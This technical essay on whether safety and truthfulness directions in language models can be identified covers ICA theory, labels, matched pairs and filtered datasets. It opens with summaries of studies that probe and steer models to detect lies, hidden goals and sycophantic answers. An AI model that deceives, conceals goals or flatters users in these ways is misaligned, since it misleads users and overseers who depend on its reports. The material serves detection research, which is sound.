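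Each direction also works in the other setting, and the instructed one is usually stronger. Subtracting either direction also reduced deception. For prompts in the spontaneous setting that had produced fabrications, 97% of responses became honest after subtracting the instructed direction and 86% after subtracting the spontaneous one, compared with 35% for random directions.

But a vector that represented "I have been told to deceive" should also make a model deceive in both settings, so this transfer doesn't identify the concept. The best steering directions came from the end of the prompt, where the cosines between the instructed and spontaneous directions at layer 35 were 0.052 and 0.008. Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that nearly orthogonal directions can have similar effects.

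### Transfer to other kinds of deception

Testing a probe on new data helps only if the nuisance feature changes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe transferred perfectly between lies about history, geography and science in a small Qwen model. However, every lie came from a prompt that began with a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe could have detected the game in all three subjects.

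Other tests used models that had not been told to deceive. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. At its usual threshold, it flagged 9% of spontaneous lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. According to the paper, the missed lies were subtle, so the low rates may not be due to a flaw in the detector.

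Some probes transfer to lies very different from the ones they were trained on. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained only on falsehoods about the context also detected models' falsehoods about themselves, with an AUC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. But in models trained to conceal a hidden goal, one of these probes (median AUC 0.908) did about as well as a measure based on the model's report of whether it had been truthful (0.913).

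Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. The best single probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. They conclude that deception is too varied for a universal detector.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) separated literal truth from what the user expects. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements met the user's expectations and true ones counted as lies. A probe for literal truth should score close to 0 on these examples, and a probe for meeting expectations close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, which matches neither prediction. They did about as badly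 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even when probes trained on single datasets miss it. But when they removed that direction and retrained the probe, they found another that worked across the datasets. They extracted five such directions, all perpendicular to one another, so even this varied labelled data didn't identify a unique direction for reading truth. Steering a smaller Llama model along the general direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along most dataset-specific directions made it slightly better.

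## Labels and matched pairs when the encoding is unknown

The linear example assumes that harm and refusal each add a fixed vector to the representation. If the encoding can be any smooth, invertible function, there may be no fixed vector to recover by subtraction. The question is then whether the data determine the latent variable itself, so that someone with unlimited examples could compute a request's harmfulness from its representation. Statisticians study this problem as nonlinear independent component analysis.

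### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals, such as recordings from four sensors that each pick up a different blend of the same four sources. In the linear version, the observations are x = Az, where z is a vector of n statistically independent latent variables and A is an unknown invertible matrix. The aim is to recover A and z from x alone.

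Independent latent variables can be recovered from linear mixtures of them if at most one has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains why. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations of the observations are the latent variables. Only their order, sign and scale remain unknown, which is harmless.

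The method fails when the variables are Gaussian. The joint density of several independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the variables leaves the density unchanged, and the rotated variables fit the data exactly as well as the true ones.

If the encoding is nonlinear, x = f(z), independence is not enough to identify the latent variables, even when they are not Gaussian. Darmois showed this with a construction in 1952, which Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999). With two latent variables, the construction starts from any quantity a computed from the representation, such as harm plus half of refusal. It then ranks all requests with the same value of a by some second quantity and records each request's percentile. The percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every value of a, so it is independent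 of a. Therefore a and the percentile are also two independent variables that generate the data.

Since a was arbitrary, we can't use independence to distinguish harm from a mixture of harm and refusal. Assumptions about the shape of the distributions don't help, because we can stretch each new variable to give it any distribution we like.

One solution is to restrict the encoding. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) discusses encodings that preserve small distances. Independent non-Gaussian variables are then identifiable up to order and sign, and approximately so if the encoding nearly preserves distances. But we have no particular reason to expect a language model to preserve distances between degrees of harm.

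Buchholz and Schölkopf also warn that some other restrictions identify the latent variables only in theory. In one experiment, the encoding was piecewise linear, which is enough to prove that it is identifiable up to a linear map. It approximately rotated each point by an angle that depended on the point's distance from the centre. When they trained a neural network starting from the correct solution, it drifted to a simpler, wrong one. The two solutions fitted the data almost equally well.

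### What a label adds

The other way out is to observe something besides x. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that every observation comes with an auxiliary variable y, such as the time of a recording or a class label. The latent variables need not be independent overall, but they must be independent for each value of y:

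log p(z | y) = q₁(z₁, y) + … + qₙ(zₙ, y).

The encoding is the same for every y, so it can't account for differences between the classes. When one converts the density of the latent variables into the density of the representation h, the encoding adds a term for how much it stretches or compresses the space at that point. This term doesn't depend on the label, so it cancels when one compares two classes:

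log p(h | unsafe) − log p(h | safe) = log p(z | unsafe) − log p(z | safe).

The left side is the log-odds of an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so anyone with enough data can estimate it. Each comparison of two label values therefore determines one function of the latent variables, however complicated the encoding is.

One function is not enough to recover n variables. At any point z, each label value has a vector of 2n entries, made up of the first derivatives of q₁ to qₙ followed by their second derivatives. Subtracting the vector for one reference label value from each of the others gives a set of differences. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that if 2n of these differences are linearly independent at every point, unlimited data determine each latent variable up to order and an invertible rescaling. Getting 2n differences requires 2n + 1 label values.

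The theorem by Hyvärinen and colleagues requires the label to affect the latent variables strongly and in many different ways. They single this out as the theorem's one assumption that isn't weak or natural.

### Two classes and two latent variables

A safe/unsafe label has two values, while the theorem needs five for just two latent variables. A small example shows what goes wrong. Let harm s and refusal r be independent within each class, with variance 1. Their means are (1, 1) for unsafe requests and (−1, −1) for safe ones. The log ratio of the class densities is

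½[(s + 1)² + (r + 1)² − (s − 1)² − (r − 1)²] = 2(s + r).

So the data determine the sum of harm and refusal, but not harm. An ideal classifier trained on these examples would report the sum.

Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, with v₁ = (s + r)/√2 and v₂ = (s − r)/√2.

| Latent variables | Unsafe mean | Safe mean | Within each class | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, r | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | independent, variance 1 | 2s + 2r |
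| v₁, v₂ | (√2, 0) | (−√2, 0) | independent, variance 1 | 2√2·v₁ |

Both rows satisfy every assumption of the model, and with a suitable encoding both produce the same representations. In the second row, only one variable differs between the classes. A researcher who prefers the explanation with the fewest changes would choose that row and conclude that the examples isolate a single concept, when two changed.

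The derivative vectors lead to the same conclusion. The first derivatives are (1 − s, 1 − r) for unsafe requests and (−1 − s, −1 − r) for safe ones, and all the second derivatives are −1. The difference is (2, 2, 0, 0), which is only one vector, and the theorem needs four. Adding classes with other means would not be enough, because the last two entries of every difference would still be zero, so at most two differences could be independent.

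*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that this failure comes from the model, not the estimation method. If the latent variables are Gaussian and the label changes only their means, some rotation of them always remains possible, however many values the label has.

With more latent variables, the alternatives include more than rotations of the whole space. If a third variable t, such as a feature of the topic, is a standard Gaussian in both classes, one can rotate v₂ and t into each other by an angle that depends smoothly on v₁. The three new variables have the same distribution in each class as the old ones. Converting v₁ and the new v₂ back then gives a "harm" variable that depends nonlinearly on harm, refusal and topic, and the data cannot rule it out.

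### Labels that change more than the means

The rotation fails once some class changes the spread of the variables. If harm has variance 4 in a third class and refusal still has variance 1, the covariance of v₁ and v₂ is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. They aren't independent in that class, so the second row of the table no longer fits.

Khemakhem and colleagues derive how many label values are needed for exponential families, a large group of distributions that includes the Gaussian. If the label controls k separate aspects of the distribution of each of n latent variables, nk + 1 sufficiently varied label values determine the variables up to a linear mixture of certain functions of them. If k is at least 2 and mild smoothness conditions hold, the mixing between variables is also removed. Gaussians whose means and variances both change have k = 2, so the required number of label values is again 2n + 1.

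Gaussians whose means alone change have k = 1, so three label values are enough to identify two variables up to a linear map. That map can matter less if the researcher knows what the classes are. If we add a class of harmful but accepted requests with mean (1, −1), its log ratio against the safe class is 2s, which depends only on harm. Taking this ratio is the nonlinear counterpart of subtracting one cell from another in the four-cell design, and it works for any invertible encoding. But the researcher must already know that the two classes differ only in harm, because the rotation shows that this can't be learned from the representations.

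A real text has far more than two latent variables. With 100 of them, the general theorem needs 201 label values. Under other assumptions, which the next section covers, n + 2 datasets can be enough for n concepts. Grading harm on a finer scale does not help if each step in severity moves the means of harm and refusal by the same amount. All the differences between grades are then multiples of (1, 1, 0, 0), so ten grades determine no more than two grades do.

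### Where real labels break the model

The theorems also require harm and refusal to be independent within each class. This is doubtful for real requests, since models probably refuse the worst unsafe requests more often than mild ones.

The way researchers obtain labels can also create dependence. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of a label computed from the observation itself. If the auxiliary variable is an observed quantity equal to z₁ + z₂, then for any given value of that sum, a higher z₁ means a lower z₂. A filter that labels requests by a score mixing harm with the tone of refusal would have this effect. Labels that a researcher sets before anyone writes the texts are safer, as are human judgements that depend only on harm.

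Text raises a more basic difficulty because it is discrete, and continuous latent variables can't correspond one-to-one to discrete data. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published version of their paper that the result also held for discrete observations, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Language models compute their representations from text, so the theorems describe an idealised version of the problem. The researchers' experiments suggest that discrete data can still identify the variables, but a proof would need a different approach.

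Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that met its assumptions, with five latent variables, 40 label values and 1,000 examples per label value. Their model, which uses the labels, recovered variables whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. Three similar models that don't use labels failed to recover the true variables.

Khemakhem and colleagues also simulated a case closer to the problem with safety probes. They tested an earlier ICA method that trains a network to predict the label and relies on the network having to separate the latent variables to do so. When they made one observed variable informative enough to predict the label by itself, the network became highly accurate without separating the latent variables. Their own method, which models the whole distribution of the data, still recovered them. The safety probes that recognised a dataset's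 phrasing similarly reached high accuracy without needing the concept.

### What matched pairs determine

A matched pair supplies a different kind of auxiliary variable. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) notes that a second, randomly perturbed view of the same item can serve as the label. Every item then has its own label value, so having too few values is no longer the obstacle. Identifiability depends instead on which latent variables change between the two members of a pair, and how they change.

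*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) proves that unlimited matched pairs determine the latent variables shared within each pair, up to an invertible function. The paper calls these shared variables "content" and the variables that may change "style". The theorem assumes that the style variables can change in every direction. The encoding can be any smooth, invertible function, and content and style can depend on each other. The theorem does not separate individual content variables or recover the style.

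In a safe/unsafe pair, the content is whatever the rewrite preserves, such as the topic and grammar, and harm is part of the style. The theorem therefore isolates the content but not harm, which is the concept the researcher wants.

The requirement that style can change in every direction also matters. Suppose harm and refusal always change by the same amount within a pair. Then s − r is the same for both members, and the data give no reason to treat it as anything but content. Only one dimension is left to change, and s, r and s + r are equally good coordinates for it, because each one determines the other two once s − r is known. In the linear example,

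h = s·a_s + r·a_r = s·(a_s + a_r) − (s − r)·a_r.

If "changing harm" means changing s while s − r stays fixed, then the harm vector is a_s + a_r = (2, 1). It points in the same direction as the fully confounded mean difference, (4, 2).

The theorem would apply better if the design were reversed, so that each pair consisted of two requests that are equally harmful but differ in topic, wording and whether the model refuses. Harm would then be the content, and the theorem would determine it up to an increasing or decreasing function. In practice, though, anything else that both members of a pair always share, such as being in English or being a request, would also count as content if it varied across the dataset. The researcher would also need to match requests by how harmful they are without already having the harm variable.

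*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen et al., 2020) studies pairs for which the researcher knows which variables are shared. If a model learns one group of coordinates for the shared variables and another for the rest, such pairs guarantee that the shared variables stay fixed as long as their coordinates do, but not that changing those coordinates leaves the other variables unchanged. Guaranteeing both properties for every variable requires further pairs that share other variables.

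Monitoring for harm requires roughly the first property, because the measured harm must not change when only the topic does. Steering requires the second property.

### Separating the variables that change

Three other results recover the individual variables, and all of them rely on pairs that differ from one another in what changes.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the latent variables are independent. In each pair, some variables keep their values and the others receive new ones. The researcher needs to know how many variables change but not which ones. If different pairs keep different sets of variables fixed, and the overlaps between these sets single out each variable, the pairs identify all the variables up to order and rescaling.

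*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) drops the assumption of independence. It assumes instead that the second member of a pair has the first member's latent variables plus a fixed shift, drawn from a limited set. If each shift affects one variable and the shifts together cover all of them, the pairs identify the variables up to order, scale and a constant. A later section discusses shifts that affect several variables at once.

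*Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) allows latent variables to cause one another. Each pair shows a situation before and after an intervention that sets one unknown variable to a new value. Other variables may change as a result. If every variable is the target in some pairs, and random influences on the variables not intervened on stay the same, the data identify the variables and the causal relations among them, up to relabelling and rescaling.

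This last model fits harm and refusal most naturally, because a change in harm can cause a language model to refuse. A harmful request and its harmless rewrite would then be a legitimate pair even though refusal also changes. But the theorem also needs pairs in which something changes refusal directly, such as an instruction to decline, and ordinary safe/unsafe data contain no such pairs.

The following table compares what each result requires with what a rewritten prompt usually provides.

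| Result | Requirement | A harmful request and its harmless rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Content stays exactly fixed, and the rest can change in every direction | Topic often moves a little, while harm and refusal tend to move together |
| Shu and colleagues | The researcher knows which variables are shared | The researcher knows only which ones the rewrite was meant to preserve |
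| Locatello and colleagues | Independent variables, with different ones changing in different pairs | Harm changes in every pair |
| Ahuja and colleagues | A limited set of fixed shifts that covers all the variables | The drop in harm varies from request to request |
| Brehmer and colleagues | One direct intervention per pair, and some pairs for every variable | Harm may be the only intended target |

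Rewriting therefore fails most of these conditions, for two reasons. Some failures come from flaws in individual pairs, and better rewriting could reduce them. The others come from the collection as a whole. Even a million perfect rewrites would not meet the last three requirements, because every pair would change only harm. Those requirements would be unnecessary if the researcher knew that each rewrite changed only harm, since the researcher could then see directly from the pairs how changing harm affects the representation.

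*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti et al., 2026) computes safety directions in language models from 1,000 safe/unsafe pairs in six categories. In one pair, a film shot shows either "a man lying still" on a city pavement or "a bloodied corpse" there. The researchers say that the matching isolates the unsafe attribute. The scene stays the same, but death, blood and gruesome wording all change together, and the model's inclination to refuse may change too.

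They then transferred the directions to image and video generators, using linear maps they had fitted only on harmless prompts. The transferred directions reduced unsafe output about as well as directions computed in the generators themselves from unsafe data. This is useful evidence that different models represent these contrasts in compatible ways. It doesn't show that the directions represent only safety, because a linear map transfers every component of a vector, including the confounded ones.

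### What next-token prediction determines

So far, the encoding could be any smooth function. Language models have a specific form that limits the possibilities. In the last step, a typical model computes the probability of each possible next token t after a text x as

p(t | x) = exp(f(x)·g(t)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(t′)),

where f(x) is the final representation of the text, g(t) is a vector for the token, and the sum runs over all tokens t′ in the vocabulary.

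Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked how much f can differ between two models of this form that make identical predictions. The argument resembles the one for labels. Comparing two tokens removes the sum:

log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(t₁) − g(t₀)).

Both models must give the same value for every text and every pair of tokens. If f has D entries and the vocabulary contains D pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, the D equations have the unique solution f(x) = A·f̃(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all texts. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and representations usually have a few thousand entries, so there are enough tokens to form D pairs.

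Here tokens play the role that label values play in the other theorems. Next-token prediction provides thousands of comparisons, rather than the single one in a safe/unsafe dataset.

This makes the problem easier because two models with the same predictions can differ only linearly in how they represent the same texts, at least in the final layer. If a linear probe detects harm in one, a corresponding linear probe detects it in the other. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extended the analysis to models that lack enough varied tokens for the original theorem. They proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. Under those conditions, a model's predictions determine whether a concept is linear in this sense.

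The matrix A can still change the angle between concept vectors. In the linear example, the harm vector (1, 0) and the refusal vector (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. If A has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), it leaves the harm vector unchanged and turns the refusal vector into (0, 1), so the cosine becomes 0. The predictions stay the same if the token vectors change to compensate. The model's predictions therefore don't determine the cosine between two concepts in the final layer.

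The result also doesn't solve the central problem, confounding, because it compares the representations of two models and confounding arises within a single one. A researcher who has downloaded a model knows its representations exactly, so there is no unknown matrix. Even so, if r = s in every example, the researcher can't tell harm from refusal.

The theorem also does not connect the representation to the latent variables behind the text. Buchholz and Schölkopf note that many identifiability proofs have two steps, first determining the latent variables up to a linear map and then removing the map. Next-token prediction alone does not complete the first step, because two models could agree up to a linear map and both represent harm in a curved way. It completes the step only if we also assume that the representation is linear in the latent variables, which is the linear representation hypothesis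 again. Most researchers also take safety directions from middle layers, where the formula for token probabilities does not apply directly.

### A common framework for the theorems

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat finding concepts in a network as identifying a generative model, which consists of a distribution over concepts and a rule that turns concepts into representations. The remaining ambiguity consists of the transformations of the true concepts that meet two conditions. The transformed concepts must have a distribution that the assumptions allow, and some allowed encoding must turn them into the same representations as the true concepts.

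If the encoding can be any smooth, invertible function, every smooth, invertible transformation passes the second test, so only labels or pairs can rule any out. Assuming a linear encoding leaves only linear transformations. In the example with two Gaussian classes, this eliminates the rotation of v₂ and t by a varying angle, which is nonlinear, but not the 45-degree rotation, which is linear and passes both tests. The linear representation hypothesis is therefore not enough to identify the concept from a confounded contrast of this kind. If the concepts were independent and non-Gaussian, the classical result for linear ICA would eliminate the 45-degree rotation as well, but harm and refusal are not independent.

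In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to data with labels or other known conditions. Their main tool is the log ratio between the concept distributions under two conditions, which is 2(s + r) in the Gaussian example. They prove that if two models give the same representations under every observed condition, some transformation maps one model's concepts to the other's and preserves all of these log ratios. A binary label provides only one log ratio that the transformation must preserve, and each additional condition adds another.

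Yi and colleagues also study when two models that agree on the observed conditions must agree on a new one. In general, the same relations between log ratios must also hold for the new condition. The Gaussian example shows how agreement can fail. Suppose the new condition starts from the safe class and raises only the first latent variable, by the full difference between the two classes. If the latent variables are harm and refusal, the new mean is (1, −1), which describes harmful requests that the model accepts. If they are v₁ and v₂, the result is the ordinary unsafe class, with s and r both at 1. The two explanations match on every safe and unsafe example but differ on what a request looks like when only the first concept changes.

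## Several datasets that each fix different concepts

Every extra condition adds a log ratio that rival explanations have to match, so enough datasets should rule all of them out. The general theorem for labels needs 2n + 1 label values, which could be thousands, because n counts every latent variable behind the text. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that needs far fewer datasets, because it recovers only the concepts the researcher wants rather than all the latent variables.

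### Concepts as filters

Rajendran and colleagues assume that the data have the form x = f(z), where z is a vector of latent variables and f is any differentiable function that maps different values of z to different values of x. An atomic concept is a vector a, and its value for a text is the inner product a·z. The vector a is therefore a reading direction, in the terms used earlier. A broader concept, such as harm that covers both violence and fraud, consists of several atomic ones. They claim only that the concepts of interest are linear in z, not that z contains the true causes of the data.

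The researcher starts with a base dataset, such as a large log of user requests, whose latent variables have density p(z). All the other datasets come from filtering it. To collect requests with harm level b, someone estimates the harm of each request, with some random error, and keeps the requests whose estimate is b. If the error is Gaussian with variance σ², the filtered dataset has a density proportional to

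p(z)·exp(−(a·z − b)²/2σ²).

A filter on several concepts multiplies p(z) by one such factor for each concept.

Two matrices summarise the collection, each with a row for every filtered dataset and a column for every concept. M shows which concepts each dataset fixes. Its entry is 1/σ² if the dataset's filter acts on that concept and 0 if it doesn't. B shows the levels at which the concepts are fixed, with b/σ² in the same places and 0 elsewhere. In the examples below, σ² is 1, so the nonzero entries are 1 in M and b in B.

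The theorem has two conditions on how varied the datasets are:

- M has rank n, the number of concepts, and there is a list of weights v, one per filtered dataset, for which vM = 0 and no entry of vB is zero.
- For any two concepts, some dataset fixes the first without fixing the second, and some dataset does the reverse.

If both hold, unlimited data determine the value of every concept for every text, up to order, scale and an added constant. The weights can exist only if there are at least n + 1 filtered datasets, so the minimum is n + 2 including the base dataset. Rajendran and colleagues show that n + 2 is also typically enough. For five concepts in data with 1,000 latent variables, that means seven datasets. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts each filter acted on.

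### How the proof works

As with labels, the proof compares densities. Write zᵢ for the value of concept i. The log ratio between filtered dataset e and the base data is

log pₑ − log p = −½ Σ Mₑᵢ·zᵢ² + Σ Bₑᵢ·zᵢ + constant.

The encoding cancels, as before. The base density p(z) also cancels, so it can have any shape. The remaining terms involve only the concepts in the filter, so the number of other latent variables doesn't matter.

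The ratio is highest where every filtered concept is at its level. These points form a surface whose dimension drops by one for each filtered concept, so the dimension gives the number of concepts in the filter. Applying the same count to the sum of two datasets' ratios gives the number of concepts filtered in at least one of them, and therefore the number filtered in both. Enough of these counts determine M up to the order of its columns. Comparing where the ratios peak then determines the levels in B, up to a shift and a sign.

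Suppose two explanations of the data have the same M and B. They must then give the same ratios for every text. Weighting the ratios by v cancels all the squared terms and leaves a sum that includes every concept. Given this sum and the squared terms in the separate ratios, each concept must have the same value in both explanations.

### Harm alone

Suppose the only concept of interest is harm, written s, and the researcher filters one pool of requests into an unsafe set at level 1 and a safe set at level −1. With the original pool, this makes three datasets, which is n + 2 for n = 1. M has the single column (1, 1) and B the single column (1, −1). Taking v = (1, −1) gives vM = 1 − 1 = 0 and vB = 1 + 1 = 2, so the theorem applies.

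The direct calculation gives the same answer:

log p(unsafe) − log p(safe) = −½(s − 1)² + ½(s + 1)² = 2s.

An ideal classifier trained on these two sets would therefore measure only harm, however nonlinear the encoding. The two-class example in the previous section gave 2(s + r) instead. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the filter acted on harm alone.

### Harm tied to topic

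Let t measure how closely a request concerns weapons. Suppose the unsafe set fixes both harm and topic at 1, and the safe set fixes both at −1. Both rows of M are then (1, 1), so its rank is 1 when it should be 2, and no dataset fixes harm without fixing topic. The log ratio between the sets is 2s + 2t. Each concept's weight is the difference between its levels in the two sets, so other levels would change the weights, but the result would still be a weighted sum of harm and topic.

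Even with the base data, this design can't identify harm and topic. The unsafe filter multiplies the base density by a factor that depends only on the distance between (s, t) and the point (1, 1), and rotating the axes doesn't change distances. Any rotated pair of concepts therefore fits the data as well as harm and topic do, provided the levels are rotated to match. More datasets that fix both concepts wouldn't help, because every new row of M would also be (1, 1).

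A researcher who already knows that a harmful set and a harmless set have the same topic level can compare them directly and get 2s, as with the labelled classes in the previous section.

### Restoring identifiability

The theorem's own remedy is to add datasets that fix one concept and leave the other free:

| Filtered dataset | Row of M (harm, topic) | Row of B (harm, topic) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests about weapons | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
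| Harmless requests on any topic | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Requests unrelated to weapons, harmful or not | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

M now has rank 2, and each concept has a dataset to itself. With v = (1, −1, −1),

vM = (1 − 1 − 0, 1 − 0 − 1) = (0, 0)

vB = (1 + 1 − 0, 1 − 0 + 1) = (2, 2).

These three sets and the base data make four datasets, which is n + 2 for two concepts.

We can check on a single request that the four datasets are enough. A harmful request that is neither about weapons nor far from the subject has s = 1 and t = 0. If we set the constants so that each log ratio has a maximum of 0, the ratio for the harmless set is −½(s + 1)² = −2, so s must be 1 or −3. The ratio for the set unrelated to weapons is −½(t + 1)² = −½, so t must be 0 or −2. The ratio for the joint set is −½. Subtracting the other two ratios from it gives 2, and this difference always equals 2s + 2t, so s + t = 1.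 Of the four possible pairs, only (1, 0) fits. This calculation assumes the levels are known, while the theorem also recovers them from the data.

Whether the condition holds depends on the levels. If the harm-only set had harm level 1, like the joint set, the first entry of vB would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the condition would fail. Rajendran and colleagues prove that such coincidences have probability zero when the levels come from a continuous random distribution and any n rows of M are linearly independent. But researchers don't choose levels at random, and someone who applies the same standard of "harmful" to both datasets gives them the same harm level. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the concepts are identifiable. They may still be, since the condition is only sufficient, and Rajendran and colleagues expect that n + 1 datasets could be enough under suitable assumptions.

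A design with one more dataset avoids the issue. The researcher collects a high set and a low set for harm while letting topic vary, then a high set and a low set for topic while letting harm vary. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) satisfy the condition whenever high and low differ, and comparing the high and low sets for each concept isolates that concept. The probes that failed on unfamiliar phrasing had no such training data.

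### Correlated concepts

The theorem requires only that the concept vectors be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Harm and refusal can therefore be statistically dependent, which is an advantage over the label theorems.

The correlation still affects the mean difference. Suppose that harm and refusal are Gaussian in the base data, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. The researcher filters on harm alone, at levels 2 and −2. Average harm in the two sets is then 1 and −1, because the filter also lets through many requests nearer the base average. Refusal follows harm, so its averages are 0.5 and −0.5. With the vectors from the first linear example, a_s = (1, 0) and a_r = (1, 1), the mean difference is

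d = 2a_s + a_r = (3, 1).

The log ratio between the sets is 4s, which does not depend on refusal. Given the same data, an ideal classifier would find harm's reading direction, (1, −1), even though the difference between the sets' means is confounded.

The example with p = ½ in the first section had this same mean difference, but the best probe there read 2s + r. The two cases differ in whether refusal helps predict the label once harm is known. If the label depends on harm alone, the best probe ignores refusal. So the n + 2 theorem is about reading concepts, and subtracting the averages of filtered datasets can still give a bad steering direction.

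### Where real datasets depart from the model

Gaussian error is probably the least worrying of the theorem's assumptions when a filter uses a single concept. Real labels usually follow a threshold, so anything sufficiently harmful counts as unsafe, whereas the Gaussian filter also drops requests that are much more harmful than b. But if the chance of an "unsafe" label depends only on harm and rises with it, the log ratio between the unsafe set and the base data still ranks requests correctly. By Bayes' rule, that log ratio is the logarithm of the chance plus a constant, so it also rises with harm. The Gaussian form matters more when one filter uses several concepts, because the proof relies on the squared terms cancelling. For the same reason, the error for each concept must have the same variance in every dataset.

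The assumption of one common base distribution is much harder to meet. Safe and unsafe requests often come from different collections, as they did in the tests of wording. If the two sources have densities p₁ and p₂, the log ratio becomes

(harm term) + log p₁(z) − log p₂(z),

and the last two terms depend on everything that distinguishes the sources. Let phrasing, u, have variance 1 in both sources and mean 1 in one and −1 in the other. If the sources are otherwise alike, they add 2u, and a classifier trained to detect harm learns 2s + 2u. Drawing from two sources thus has the same effect as filtering on phrasing along with harm. The cure is to filter both sets out of one pool and keep the pool as base data. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary logs, however, which is presumably one reason researchers use separate collections in the first place.

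Rewritten pairs don't fit the model either. The theorem covers data that researchers select from an existing pool. When a language model turns a harmful request into a harmless one, it creates a new text, and there is no guarantee that this text could have come from the same pool. A different theory applies to pairs in which something changes.

The theorem also identifies whatever quantity the filter estimates, which may not be the one in the dataset's name. If annotators consistently count alarming wording (u) half as much as actual harm (s), every "harm" filter acts on s + ½u. The theorem will recover that sum, because it is a valid atomic concept. Further datasets built with the same annotators would not reveal the discrepancy, since their filters would act on the same sum.

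### The argument for averaging

Rajendran and colleagues also used their framework to explain why mean differences work well for steering. Their example is inference-time intervention, an earlier method that tries to make a model more truthful by adding vectors to some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The vectors are mean differences between true and false answers to the same questions.

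Rajendran and colleagues offer the following argument as a heuristic, not a proof. Each pair's difference contains a fixed change in truth, plus shifts in other concepts that are specific to the question. If the questions are diverse enough, these other shifts are uncorrelated across pairs, so they shrink when the differences are averaged, leaving a vector parallel to the concept vector a.

Diversity isn't enough for this conclusion. The average of many uncorrelated shifts converges to their mean, whatever that is. If the representation is linear, then with unlimited pairs

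d = (average change in truth)·a_truth + Σ (average change in concept j)·a_j,

where the sum runs over all the other concepts and a_j is the steering direction for concept j. These concepts drop out only if each of them changes by zero on average. This zero-average-shift condition is weaker than perfect matching, since one true answer can be longer than its false partner if another is shorter by as much. But varied questions don't help if true answers are longer in every subject.

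Even when the condition holds, the average is the steering direction a_truth, which need not be parallel to the reading direction a, as in the first linear example. The n + 2 theorem doesn't imply that the two are parallel, because it leaves an arbitrary linear change of coordinates undetermined.

### Whether the shifts average to zero

True and false answers differ systematically in practice. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions and the source of the pairs in the steering experiments. It used the newer version, which has one true and one false answer for each of 790 questions. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators kept the two answers similar in format and length where possible.

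Without seeing the questions, a simple classifier told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, using six surface features that included length, hedging and the number of negations. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

Diversity of topics can't average out this shift, because the right reply to a misconception is often "no", whether it's about health or history. A mean difference from these pairs would therefore probably include a component for negation. The steering experiments used an older version of the benchmark, whose exact figures may differ.

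Namjoo and colleagues reduced the imbalance by removing the pairs that contributed most to it. With 476 pairs left, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528. This brings the average shift close to zero for the six features, though not necessarily for others. They also trained larger classifiers on both versions of the dataset and tested them on 131 questions where the false answer had the features typical of true ones. The accuracy of a classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7% with the original dataset to 45.0% with the smaller one. That is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so the smaller dataset probably still contained some misleading cues.

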